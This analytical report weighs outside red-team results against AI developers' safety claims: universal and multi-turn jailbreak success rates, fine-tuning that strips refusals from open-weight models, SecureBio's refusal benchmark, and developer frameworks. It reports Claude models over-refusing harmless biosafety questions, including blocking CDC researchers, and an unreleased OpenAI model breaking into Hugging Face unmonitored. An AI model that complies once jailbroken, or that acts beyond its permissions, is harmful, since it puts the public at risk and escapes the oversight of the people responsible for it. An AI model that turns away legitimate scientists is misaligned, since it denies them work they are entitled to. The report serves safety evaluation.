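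The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, but FAR.AI found none for two models. These findings are compatible because the two groups tested different models and used different methods. FAR.AI tried a fixed list of attacks, while the institute's experts could study a model's responses and invent new ones. A model that resists every attack on the list may still fail after several hours of expert work.

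The institute doesn't name the models in these comparisons, so nobody can check the times against what each developer said at release. The longer times broadly support OpenAI's claim that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, at least for biology. But seven hours is about one working day, and a determined attacker could hire an expert or spend months learning.

With the jailbreaks the institute found, the models' answers were also nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Even so, the institute cautions that high compliance may not mean high risk, because the compliance rate doesn't show whether the information is correct or whether a novice could use it.

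### Do safeguards weaken in longer conversations?

FAR.AI's attacks mostly used a single message, sometimes with a fixed follow-up. Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, tested what happens when an attacker can adapt during a conversation. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, ran 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks on 15 hosted models. Published in May, their report gives these attack success rates, among others:

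| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4's rate rose ninefold from single prompts to multi-turn conversations, so a low rate on single prompts doesn't guarantee a low rate in conversation. Turning on reasoning cut Grok's multi-turn rate by about half, so two customers using the same model with different settings may get very different protection.

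But the two sets of tests probably differ in more than the number of turns. All three of Amazon's Nova models did much worse on single prompts than in conversation, which would be odd if only the number of turns had changed. The single prompts and the conversations also cover different topics.

The Cisco results are weak evidence against developers' safety determinations because they cover every kind of harmful content, including hate speech, profanity and unqualified professional advice, not just catastrophic risks. In the multi-turn tests, Cisco made only about five attacks per model on each topic, too few to judge a model's defences on any single topic. Conley and Chang also caution that they tested the underlying models, not finished products with extra filters.

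In a later test, Cisco's researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in July by Constantin (2026) in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. The headline also gives attack success rates of up to 88%. That figure matches the May result for Grok 4.1 Fast across all kinds of harm, but Grok wasn't one of the three chatbots in the biology test.

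The July result shows that the three chatbots' safeguards could fail quickly, even for biology. It doesn't show that universal jailbreaks are easy to find, and how much it matters depends on what the chatbots wrote.

### What happens when a user simply asks?

A safeguard can also fail without any jailbreak, by letting through a dangerous question or by blocking a harmless one. FAR.AI used only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score. SecureBio built a test called BioTIER to measure both kinds of mistake.

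*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) contains 542 questions, all written by scientists with doctorates. Of these, 249 concern the most dangerous information, and SecureBio thinks models should refuse to answer them for the general public. Another 149 concern research that could be misused, and it thinks models should answer these only for verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, although many come close to a dangerous subject, and models should answer them.

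SecureBio asked each of 52 models every question ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of the questions it should have refused, 96.4%, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 95.5%. The older o3 and GPT-5 refused about 73%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused 41.1%. SecureBio attributes Haiku's low score to Anthropic's practice of reserving its strongest protections for its most capable models, so the score doesn't contradict the company's safety claims.

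Anthropic's cautious models also refused many harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, while most of the 52 models answered more than 98%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes excessive refusal as a problem for only a minority of models. But the two Claude models mainly refused questions on subjects such as biosafety, which are close to dangerous ones, rather than questions on ordinary biology. People who work on preventing outbreaks are among the most likely to ask about these subjects. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak.

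SecureBio repeated the test on four models on 2 July, only weeks after the first round, and three had changed a great deal.

| Model | Refused in May | Refused on 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

Gemini's improvement almost certainly came from a new filter. In May, none of its refusals came from a filter outside the model, but by July almost all did. Gemini still answered nearly all the harmless questions, so Google had made Gemini safer without making it noticeably less useful. Publishing the May score in July would have misrepresented the product people were using by then.

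GPT-5.5's decline is harder to explain. The model was already answering almost all of SecureBio's harmless questions in May, so OpenAI seems to have had little reason to loosen a filter for blocking legitimate science. OpenAI treats the model as High capability in biology, so it has to keep the safeguards adequate at launch and afterward.

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same week as SecureBio's second round and ranked them in the opposite order. GPT-5.5 withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks, while many attacks on Gemini succeeded. In SecureBio's test, GPT-5.5 answered almost half of the questions that SecureBio wanted it to refuse, and Gemini refused far more of them.

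Part of the explanation is that random search found Gemini's universal jailbreaks only outside biology, while SecureBio asked only about biology. The two organisations also define harmful requests differently. FAR.AI looked for technical requests with little legitimate use. SecureBio included research questions that OpenAI may be willing to answer for anyone, so a model that answers them may be following its developer's policy.

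A difference in policy can't explain all of GPT-5.5's score, though. In July it answered about 190 of the 398 questions on average. Even if those included all 149 research questions, about 41 were among the 249 most dangerous ones. Marshall and colleagues count any substantive answer as a failure to refuse, accurate or not, so their test doesn't measure how useful those answers would be to an attacker.

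Almost every model did poorly on one subject, which SecureBio doesn't name for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models answered every question on it, and it accounted for more than 40% of the cases in which the four most cautious Claude models answered questions they should have refused. Developers may have overlooked the subject, or they may consider it less dangerous than SecureBio does.

Some developers now publish their own results on this test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 64.6% on the questions a model should refuse, the second highest of the 13 models in its comparison, but eight Claude models scored above 90% in SecureBio's own test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a broader index in December that also rewards models for answering harmless requests and tests whether refusals survive common jailbreaks.

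An attacker who is refused by one model can try another. Someone who put SecureBio's dangerous questions to all four models it retested in July would have got answers to about 60% of the questions. Claude Opus 4.8 answered none of the questions that the other three all refused.

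## What do tests of downloadable models show?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it, including by removing its refusals. Outside testers have defeated the refusals of models from several companies, often with little effort, but few of their results contradict developers' claims. The claims that matter for a downloadable model are about how much harm it could help cause once its refusals are gone. OpenAI made such a claim about its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

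Developers can cite safeguards to defend releasing a hosted model, but this defense mostly fails for an open-weight model. Filters, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's computers, so they don't cover a copy running on someone else's. Trained refusals come with the parameters, but further training can remove them. As Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the developer also can't see what people do with the model or take it back.

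A mistaken determination is much harder to correct for a downloadable model than for a hosted one. If someone finds a better elicitation method after release, the developer can add a filter to a hosted model, but not to copies people have already downloaded. The developer's determination about a downloadable model therefore has to hold up against methods that nobody has invented yet.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

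Before releasing its open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI trained versions of the larger one to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even these versions did not reach the High capability level in either area.

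*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least $1 million for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Zhang argues that developers should always specify the attacker's skills, money and time before they test, because a result means little without those details.

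The OpenAI team first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. The team then trained it further in biology, with a web browser, and separately in hacking.

The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four other tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. Letting several copies answer each question and taking the most popular answer didn't help. The hacking version did worse than o3, which OpenAI considered well below its "High" capability level in cybersecurity.

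OpenAI had tried to limit what gpt-oss learned by filtering hazardous material out of its training data and roughly halving several biology datasets. This seems to have made little difference. When the team removed the refusals from o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, o4-mini and gpt-oss got similar biology scores.

OpenAI also considered how much gpt-oss would add to the risk from open-weight models that were already available. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those models already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the other companies' models no harmful training, so they probably underestimated them. Correcting this would make gpt-oss look less dangerous by comparison, which would strengthen OpenAI's case that it added little risk. But every developer can argue that its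 model is only slightly better than the last one, and small improvements can add up, as OpenAI had recognised a few weeks earlier with ChatGPT agent.

The weakest part of the biology determination is the comparison with o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High but "on the cusp" of it, so showing that gpt-oss was no better than o3 left little room for error. If, as a precaution, OpenAI had treated gpt-oss as High, as it did with ChatGPT agent, it would have needed safeguards that users couldn't remove, and it would probably have had to keep the model hosted.

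### Has the determination survived?

The laboratory trial with 153 novices gives OpenAI limited, indirect support, because o3 was among the models that made no clear difference. If harmful training makes gpt-oss only about as capable as o3, the model probably wouldn't have helped the participants much more.

Outsiders have tested gpt-oss itself, mostly as an ordinary model. CAISI, UK AISI's American counterpart, compared its hacking scores with those of other models. It scored 42.2 on CVE-Bench and 49.5 on Cybench, while GPT-5 scored 65.6 and 73.5. Claude Opus 4 scored slightly lower than gpt-oss on Cybench, at 46.9. In Fort's experiments, gpt-oss successfully explained the OpenBSD flaw, but that also falls far short of carrying out a complete attack. NBC News got past the gpt-oss models' refusals with a jailbreak, but OpenAI's determination already assumed that attackers would remove the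 refusals.

None of these results overturns the determination, and none came from a demanding test of it. To overturn it, an outside group would need to train gpt-oss further and show that it had moved well past o3 or, better, that it gave novices substantial help. Removing the refusals again would add no new evidence. On OpenAI's own assumptions, matching its effort could cost more than a million dollars in computing alone, which few university groups can afford, though a cheaper training method might do better than OpenAI's.

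### Removing refusals from 21 models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well refusals survive when someone modifies a model. The team tried nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of the 21 were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. For each combination of model and modification, the team searched through 40 settings for the most harmful result.

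An automated grader scored the modified models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. Because heavy modification can also make a model less capable, the team counted only settings where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. Without this limit, the version of Qwen3-8B with the highest harmfulness score got 18% on the general test, down from 59%, and would have been a poor assistant for any purpose.

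Even with the condition, at least one modification pushed every model's harmfulness score above 0.74. Ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One Mistral model already scored 0.64 before modification, so modification didn't cause all of the harmfulness. Training on harmless material also weakened refusals, so a company that adapts a model for customer service could accidentally damage its safeguards.

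The special training helped very little. One defended model's worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended version's, but the defended model had already lost much of its general ability before the attacks began, scoring about 0.18 on the general test instead of 0.45. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood full-strength attacks. Some did better against a deliberately weakened attack. In the best case, a carefully tuned defence cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07.

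The largest of the 21 models had about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable open-weight models of 2026, so the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) overstates their standing by calling them leading models. Early tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so size didn't seem to protect them. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers, warns in the same announcement that people could use a capable model without its safeguards to do more harm than anyone could by hand. But a model can write thousands of scam emails without coming near a capability threshold for biological weapons.

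The results do little to show that the models' developers made false claims. Meta, which makes Llama, has published capability thresholds, but a model doesn't cross one just by losing its refusals. In 2025, Ho and Berg found no published information about any testing for biological risk by Mistral or by Alibaba, which makes Qwen. The results conflict most clearly with academic work on defences. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, while outside testers found that the best defences lasted only several hundred. Part of this gap arises because some of the defences' designers had weaker attacks in mind.

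### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Attackers may not need to modify an open-weight model to bypass its safeguards. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The team used harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request when asked directly, but three jailbreaks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain.

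| Jailbreak | Attacker's time | Success rate across domains |
|---|---|---|
| Already public | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| Second | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Third | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The public jailbreak had circulated on social media for DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2. It worked unchanged on the new model, so DeepSeek had evidently not fixed the weakness. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability on biology, chemistry and coding tasks. UK AISI found that V4-Pro was about as good at hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier.

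FAR.AI tested a model hosted by DeepSeek, through the company's API. DeepSeek could still add a filter to that service, but the filter wouldn't protect the copies that people run themselves.

Struppek and colleagues don't cite any framework or claim by DeepSeek that its refusals would resist attack. Ho and Berg had also found no published information about biological risk testing at DeepSeek. The result reveals a serious weakness, but without such a claim it doesn't contradict the company. It does count against the conclusion that the model was safe because it refused every direct request.

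### Moonshot's Kimi models

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, made some claims about its Kimi models, though the first came only after an outside test. In July 2026, Mindgard jailbroke Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm and got advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. bdnews24's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which draws on a BBC report, quotes Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, as saying that a jailbroken Kimi would then offer unprompted advice on other "nefarious" topics. Mindgard also believed that attackers could use a compromised K2.6 to run code on its computing infrastructure and connect to the internet. That would be a security flaw in the system running the model, largely unrelated to the model's ability to give advice on weapons.

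Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later, but said it heard nothing until the BBC contacted Moonshot in September. Moonshot then began an internal review and said it welcomed outside scrutiny. It told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests.

Moonshot's reply doesn't conflict with Mindgard's finding, because a model can refuse nearly every direct harmful request and still comply when jailbroken. FAR.AI found this in a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but up to 99.4% under attack (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). The bdnews24 article gives no success rate for Mindgard's jailbreaks and no indication of whether an expert checked the advice, so it is weak evidence about how much the models would help a real attacker.

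In July 2026, before Moonshot published Kimi K3's parameters, government testers at UK AISI and CAISI measured its hacking ability more carefully (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop attacks. In a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, K3 reached step 17 on average. The most capable American models, tested with their external safeguards turned off, averaged 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so these results fall well short of showing that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

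In October, Moonshot said it had reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking ability before publishing the parameters, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). For an open-weight model, a claim about capability is more relevant than a refusal rate, because an attacker can't recover a missing ability simply by removing refusals, although further training might restore some of it.

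Kimi K3.1 Pro still had considerable hacking ability after the reduction. On 8 December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones, though neither completed the hardest. Mythos 5 had been among the leading hosted models in June. The result doesn't disprove Moonshot's claim, because the company said only that it had reduced the model's ability, and K3.1 Pro may have been even better at hacking beforehand. Checking the claim would require comparing the model with the version from before the reduction.

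## What did developers promise their safeguards would do?

Leading developers of hosted models promise that the risk of a catastrophe will be acceptably low with their safeguards in place, but they don't promise to stop every jailbreak. They judge for themselves what risk is acceptable. xAI once went further and said its models would answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions, but it had dropped that limit from its framework by June 2026.

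### What the frameworks say

To tell whether a jailbreak contradicts a promise, a tester needs to know which harms and attackers the promise covers, and how badly the safeguards must fail to break the promise. The table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's wording on misuse of a released model with the wording in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and two versions of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025, 2026).

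| Framework | Harms | Attackers | Standard for safeguards | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Catastrophic damage from known types of chemical or biological weapon | People with basic technical backgrounds | At least as robust as the protections of May 2025 | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Mainly novices, in biology | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk | None |
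| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Severe harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation | Anyone misusing a released or stolen model | Remaining risk at an "acceptable level" | None |
| xAI, December 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons | Malicious users | Few answers to restricted questions | Fewer than 1 in 20 |
| xAI, June 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control | Malicious actors, including states | Risk must be "acceptable" | None |

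Meta also has a framework, one of twelve listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and criticised the use of words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

One of Anthropic's promises is that its filters will be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, models that screen what users ask and what Claude writes. This would be easy to test by running the same jailbreaks against the old and new filters, but outsiders have no access to the old ones.

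Google DeepMind also reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if competitors' similarly capable models are already available with few safeguards. A tester who jailbreaks Gemini would therefore also have to show that an attacker couldn't easily get the same help elsewhere. FAR.AI's comparison provides some evidence of this, since attacks that worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on the Claude and GPT models, but Grok 4.5 did even worse than Gemini. Google DeepMind admits that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the framework as an improvement overall, but one that still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

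OpenAI may likewise relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. It would have to confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the whole industry.

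The OpenAI framework describes three claims a company might make about malicious users. The company might claim that these users can't get dangerous help because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks. It might accept that the model sometimes helps them, but claim that monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm. Or it might claim that only people it trusts have access. A successful jailbreak directly contradicts only the claim about refusals.

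OpenAI says it will choose a measure for each safeguard and a score the safeguard must reach. Its framework doesn't give those scores, so outsiders can't use them. AI Lab Watch calls the standard for High models "super vague" and says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

The 2025 framework doesn't define adequate safeguards for Critical models. In it, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified them. OpenAI was still using this framework on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Anyone testing Astra's safeguards therefore has to look for the standard in documents about that model.

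### xAI's answer-rate target

In December 2025, xAI said it would deploy only systems that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It measured this on an internal set of harmless and restricted questions that it developed with SecureBio. The restricted subjects included planning an attack, getting around controls on dangerous supplies, and laboratory methods for pathogens that infect animals.

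A promise that Grok will answer fewer than 5% of restricted questions is much easier to contradict than a promise of acceptable risk. If a tester asked Grok 100 of these questions and it answered 15, the true rate would almost certainly be above 5%. The tester wouldn't need to estimate how many attackers exist or how much the answers would help them.

Two ambiguities still made the target hard to enforce. The questions were private, so an outsider had to write others and argue that xAI would have restricted them too. xAI also didn't say whether the limit applied to jailbreaks. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* had pointed out the same omission in an earlier version. The omission matters because FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in chemistry got answers to at least 75% of the requests, 15 times xAI's limit.

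SecureBio's BioTIER test gives a rough check without jailbreaks. In May 2026, Grok 4.20 answered about 20% of the 398 questions that SecureBio wanted it to refuse, four times xAI's limit. But 149 of those questions concern research that could be misused, and xAI may not have restricted all of them. The roughly 79 questions that Grok answered could all have been in that group, so the result suggests but doesn't prove that xAI was missing its target.

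In SecureBio's second round, on 2 July, Grok's answer rate was 32%. xAI's new framework, which had taken effect two days earlier, set no target for that rate. xAI now says it will release a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, after allowing for a margin of safety. It mentions risk tiers and thresholds but gives no figures for them. Grok did worse than in the first round, but the result contradicted less of what xAI was promising at the time.

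The new document is broader in other ways. It covers manipulation and acknowledges that leading models with suitable software can give meaningful help with cyberattacks. In December, xAI had relied on its basic refusal policy for cyberattacks because outside assessments rated its models below a human professional. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies revise frameworks without explaining the changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether they are adapting sensibly or weakening their commitments.

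xAI's standing fell that summer. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved xAI from fourth place to seventh and Meta from sixth to fourth. The index grades a company's safety practices as a whole, so these changes aren't a verdict on the answer-rate target.

A target can be testable and still offer little protection. If a model had a 5% chance of answering a restricted question on each try, independent of earlier tries, someone who asked 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. AI Lab Watch thought xAI's target would do little to prevent misuse even if it did cover jailbreaks, and that meeting it would be poor evidence of safety. It also noted that xAI hadn't said whether it met the target.

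### Why "acceptable risk" is hard to refute

Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak that makes a model answer 90% of dangerous biology requests. The developer can reply that most of the information is available elsewhere, that a novice couldn't use it, that monitoring would have caught a real attacker, or that a competitor's model gives the same help. Some of these replies may be true. Even if they were all false, the tester would still have to show that the remaining risk exceeded the level the developer was willing to accept, and the developer hasn't specified that level.

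An outsider trying to refute such a claim would need to estimate how likely an attack is with the safeguards in place, how many people it would harm, and how much of that risk the model adds. Researchers disagree widely about all three. A real attack carried out with the model's help would be strong evidence against the claim, but safeguards are meant to prevent such attacks.

Vague wording has a legitimate purpose. A developer that committed to a single number might concentrate on the questions that count towards it and neglect other dangers. It might also block harmless research to stay under the limit. But a company can promise a numerical minimum and still use its judgment about everything else.

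### Monitoring, bans and patches

Developers rely on several safeguards that a jailbreak test can't measure, such as account bans. Suppose an attacker has to misuse a model every day for 60 days, and the developer has a 5% chance each day of detecting the misuse and banning the account. The attacker has only about a 4.6% chance of lasting all 60 days on one account, but a researcher who jailbreaks the same model in a single day has a 95% chance of avoiding a ban. The researcher's success therefore doesn't contradict a safeguard claim that relies on bans.

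But the same attacker might open a new account after each ban. They would need to do this about three times in 60 days on average, which is inconvenient but would hardly stop them. The value of bans depends on whether the developer can recognise a returning user, and companies rarely publish evidence about this.

Developers shouldn't get full credit for monitoring just because outsiders can't see it. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. This was a failure of internal monitoring, which is separate from customer monitoring, but it shows that a company can have a monitoring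 system and not apply it where it turns out to be needed.

OpenAI has since extended its internal monitoring and aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Customers can't test whether OpenAI meets these targets. Numerical targets like these are useful to outsiders only if they can measure the results themselves or the developer lets an auditor do so.

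A promise to fix known jailbreaks quickly is easier to check. A tester can report a jailbreak, then rerun it over the following weeks to see whether its success rate falls. If it still works long after the report, that is direct evidence against the promise, whatever level of overall risk the developer accepts.

### Claude Opus 4 and the six-hour bypass

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had passed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to the company's *System Card* (2025). The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at the lower ASL-2 standard, so a jailbreak of Sonnet 4 would not have contradicted Anthropic's claims about ASL-3.

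FAR.AI then reported that it had bypassed Claude Opus 4's safeguards after about six hours and obtained content about chemical weapons. Whether this contradicts Anthropic's claim to have put strong protections in place depends on what those protections were meant to prevent.

Anthropic had aimed its ASL-3 deployment measures at biological weapons, and in particular at universal jailbreaks. On that reading, FAR.AI's result was out of scope because it involved chemical weapons. It may also not have been a universal jailbreak, since getting chemical weapons content doesn't show that the same method would work on most dangerous biology requests.

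Anthropic's own tests support the point about scope. The company gave Opus 4 a large set of direct requests that clearly violated its usage policy, on subjects from biological weapons to hate speech. Without the ASL-3 safeguards, the model responded harmlessly to 98.43% of them. When Anthropic reran the biology requests with the safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful response, but the overall rate rose only to 98.76% because the remaining harmful responses were on other subjects. The tests used single requests, so they are weak evidence of how the safeguards would hold up against six hours of deliberate effort.

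The objection about scope is reasonable, but Anthropic's threshold grouped chemical weapons with biological ones, so a reader who knew only the threshold's name would reasonably have expected the safeguards to cover both. The system card says the safeguards had "a particular focus on biological risk mitigation", which doesn't exclude chemical weapons.

The bypass took six hours. If Anthropic's filters were screening for chemical weapons content, that was enough time to defeat the same kind of defence that protected against biological weapons. Otherwise, the six hours mostly measured the model's trained refusals, and the result is much weaker evidence about ASL-3. Trying the same method on a broad set of biology requests and counting how many worked would have been the obvious way to find out.

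Six hours was not especially fast for the time, since UK AISI's experts broke some models in minutes. But Anthropic would still have needed its monitoring and bans to stop a determined attacker, and FAR.AI's result does not show whether either would have worked.

FAR.AI showed that Claude Opus 4 could provide chemical weapons content despite its ASL-3 safeguards, but it did not show that the safeguards failed to do what Anthropic intended. The result is stronger evidence against the impression that ASL-3 protected against every weapon named in the threshold.

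Anthropic's current policy covers chemical and biological weapons together, so such a finding would now fall within the scope of its promises.

### AIM Intelligence and Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, AIM Intelligence, a South Korean security company, announced that it had got past the safeguards on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had released the model earlier that month, while the May 2025 version of its policy was still in force. So Anthropic's defenders could object, as they could with Opus 4, that a result about chemical weapons is outside the policy's scope, but a result about biological weapons would be clearly within it.

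AIM Intelligence made its case in an announcement, whereas FAR.AI published a technical report with its leaderboard. An announcement can show that a safeguard failed on some request, particularly if the developer confirms it. To judge whether the jailbreak was universal, readers need to know how many requests AIM Intelligence tried and how many succeeded.

They also need to know whether the jailbreak used the Claude app or the API, whether Anthropic banned the account, and whether it still worked after Anthropic learned of it. Without the success rate and the subject, a jailbreak announcement is only weak evidence that Anthropic's safeguards fell short of its standard.

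### What Anthropic's 2026 revision changed

Anthropic replaced its policy on 24 February 2026 and had published five versions of the new one by 8 July. Suppose outsiders find a jailbreak that reliably gives novices help with a known biological weapon, report it to Anthropic, and show that it still works two months later.

The May 2025 version allowed the release on the condition that Anthropic had implemented the required ASL-3 safeguards. Under that version, the outsiders' result would have cast doubt on whether Anthropic had met the condition. Anthropic could have argued that it had implemented the safeguards and they had failed, but two months of inaction would have made that argument hard to defend.

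In the current version, the strongest safeguard standard is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its model won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This will probably require a strong case that its safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent". The two-month jailbreak would be powerful evidence that Anthropic wasn't meeting this standard. But Anthropic only expects to meet it and doesn't guarantee that it will, so the jailbreak would show that its expectation was wrong, not that it had broken a promise.

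Anthropic still says without qualification that it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. To contradict that, outside testers would have to show that the protections had got worse, for example by finding that a jailbreak blocked in January works in June. Finding a jailbreak that would have worked all along wouldn't show this.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to competition. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. It now argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic admits that this situation hadn't yet arisen. The argument is a better reason for not promising a pause than for not promising that a released model's safeguards will meet a stated standard, since a company can publish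 a test score without stopping its research.

The revision also gives outsiders some new claims to check. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which are supposed to explain how its models' capabilities, the possible attacks and the safeguards relate to each other, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. If a report relied on jailbreaks being rare or short-lived, the two-month jailbreak would contradict that step in its argument. How often outsiders can check claims this way will depend on how much detail Anthropic publishes, since it can redact sensitive material.

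Outside experts may see more than the public does. Anthropic says that since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. A reviewer with access to monitoring records could check claims about bans, which a jailbreak test cannot do.

As one of its measures for models that can automate research, Anthropic also intends its own testers to become better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined. If bounty hunters kept finding serious jailbreaks that Anthropic's staff had missed, the company would be falling short of this goal. But only Anthropic knows which jailbreaks its staff had already found, so outsiders could judge this only if the company published the comparison.

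## How dangerous were the published outputs?

A jailbroken model's answer may be wrong, incomplete or no more useful than a library book, so a successful jailbreak is weak evidence of danger until an expert has assessed the answer. In 2025 and 2026, three American news organisations reported what experts thought of such answers. Several were alarmed, while the companies mostly replied that the answers would not have helped anyone. Neither side published enough for readers to tell who was right.

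### NBC News and a single jailbreak

For NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (October 2025), reporters tried one jailbreak on four OpenAI models and on the company's flagship, GPT-5. Their questions covered subjects from bank fraud to biological weapons, and they got hundreds of answers.

| Model | Harmful questions answered |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 97.2% (243 of 250) |
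| o4-mini | 93% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% |
| GPT-5 | None of 20 |

GPT-5's result is encouraging, but the sample is small. At the usual 95% confidence level, a model that refuses 20 times in a row could answer up to 14% of such questions. ChatGPT switched free users to GPT-5-mini after ten messages in five hours, so they could easily reach the weaker model. The latest versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok all refused when NBC News tried the jailbreak with questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

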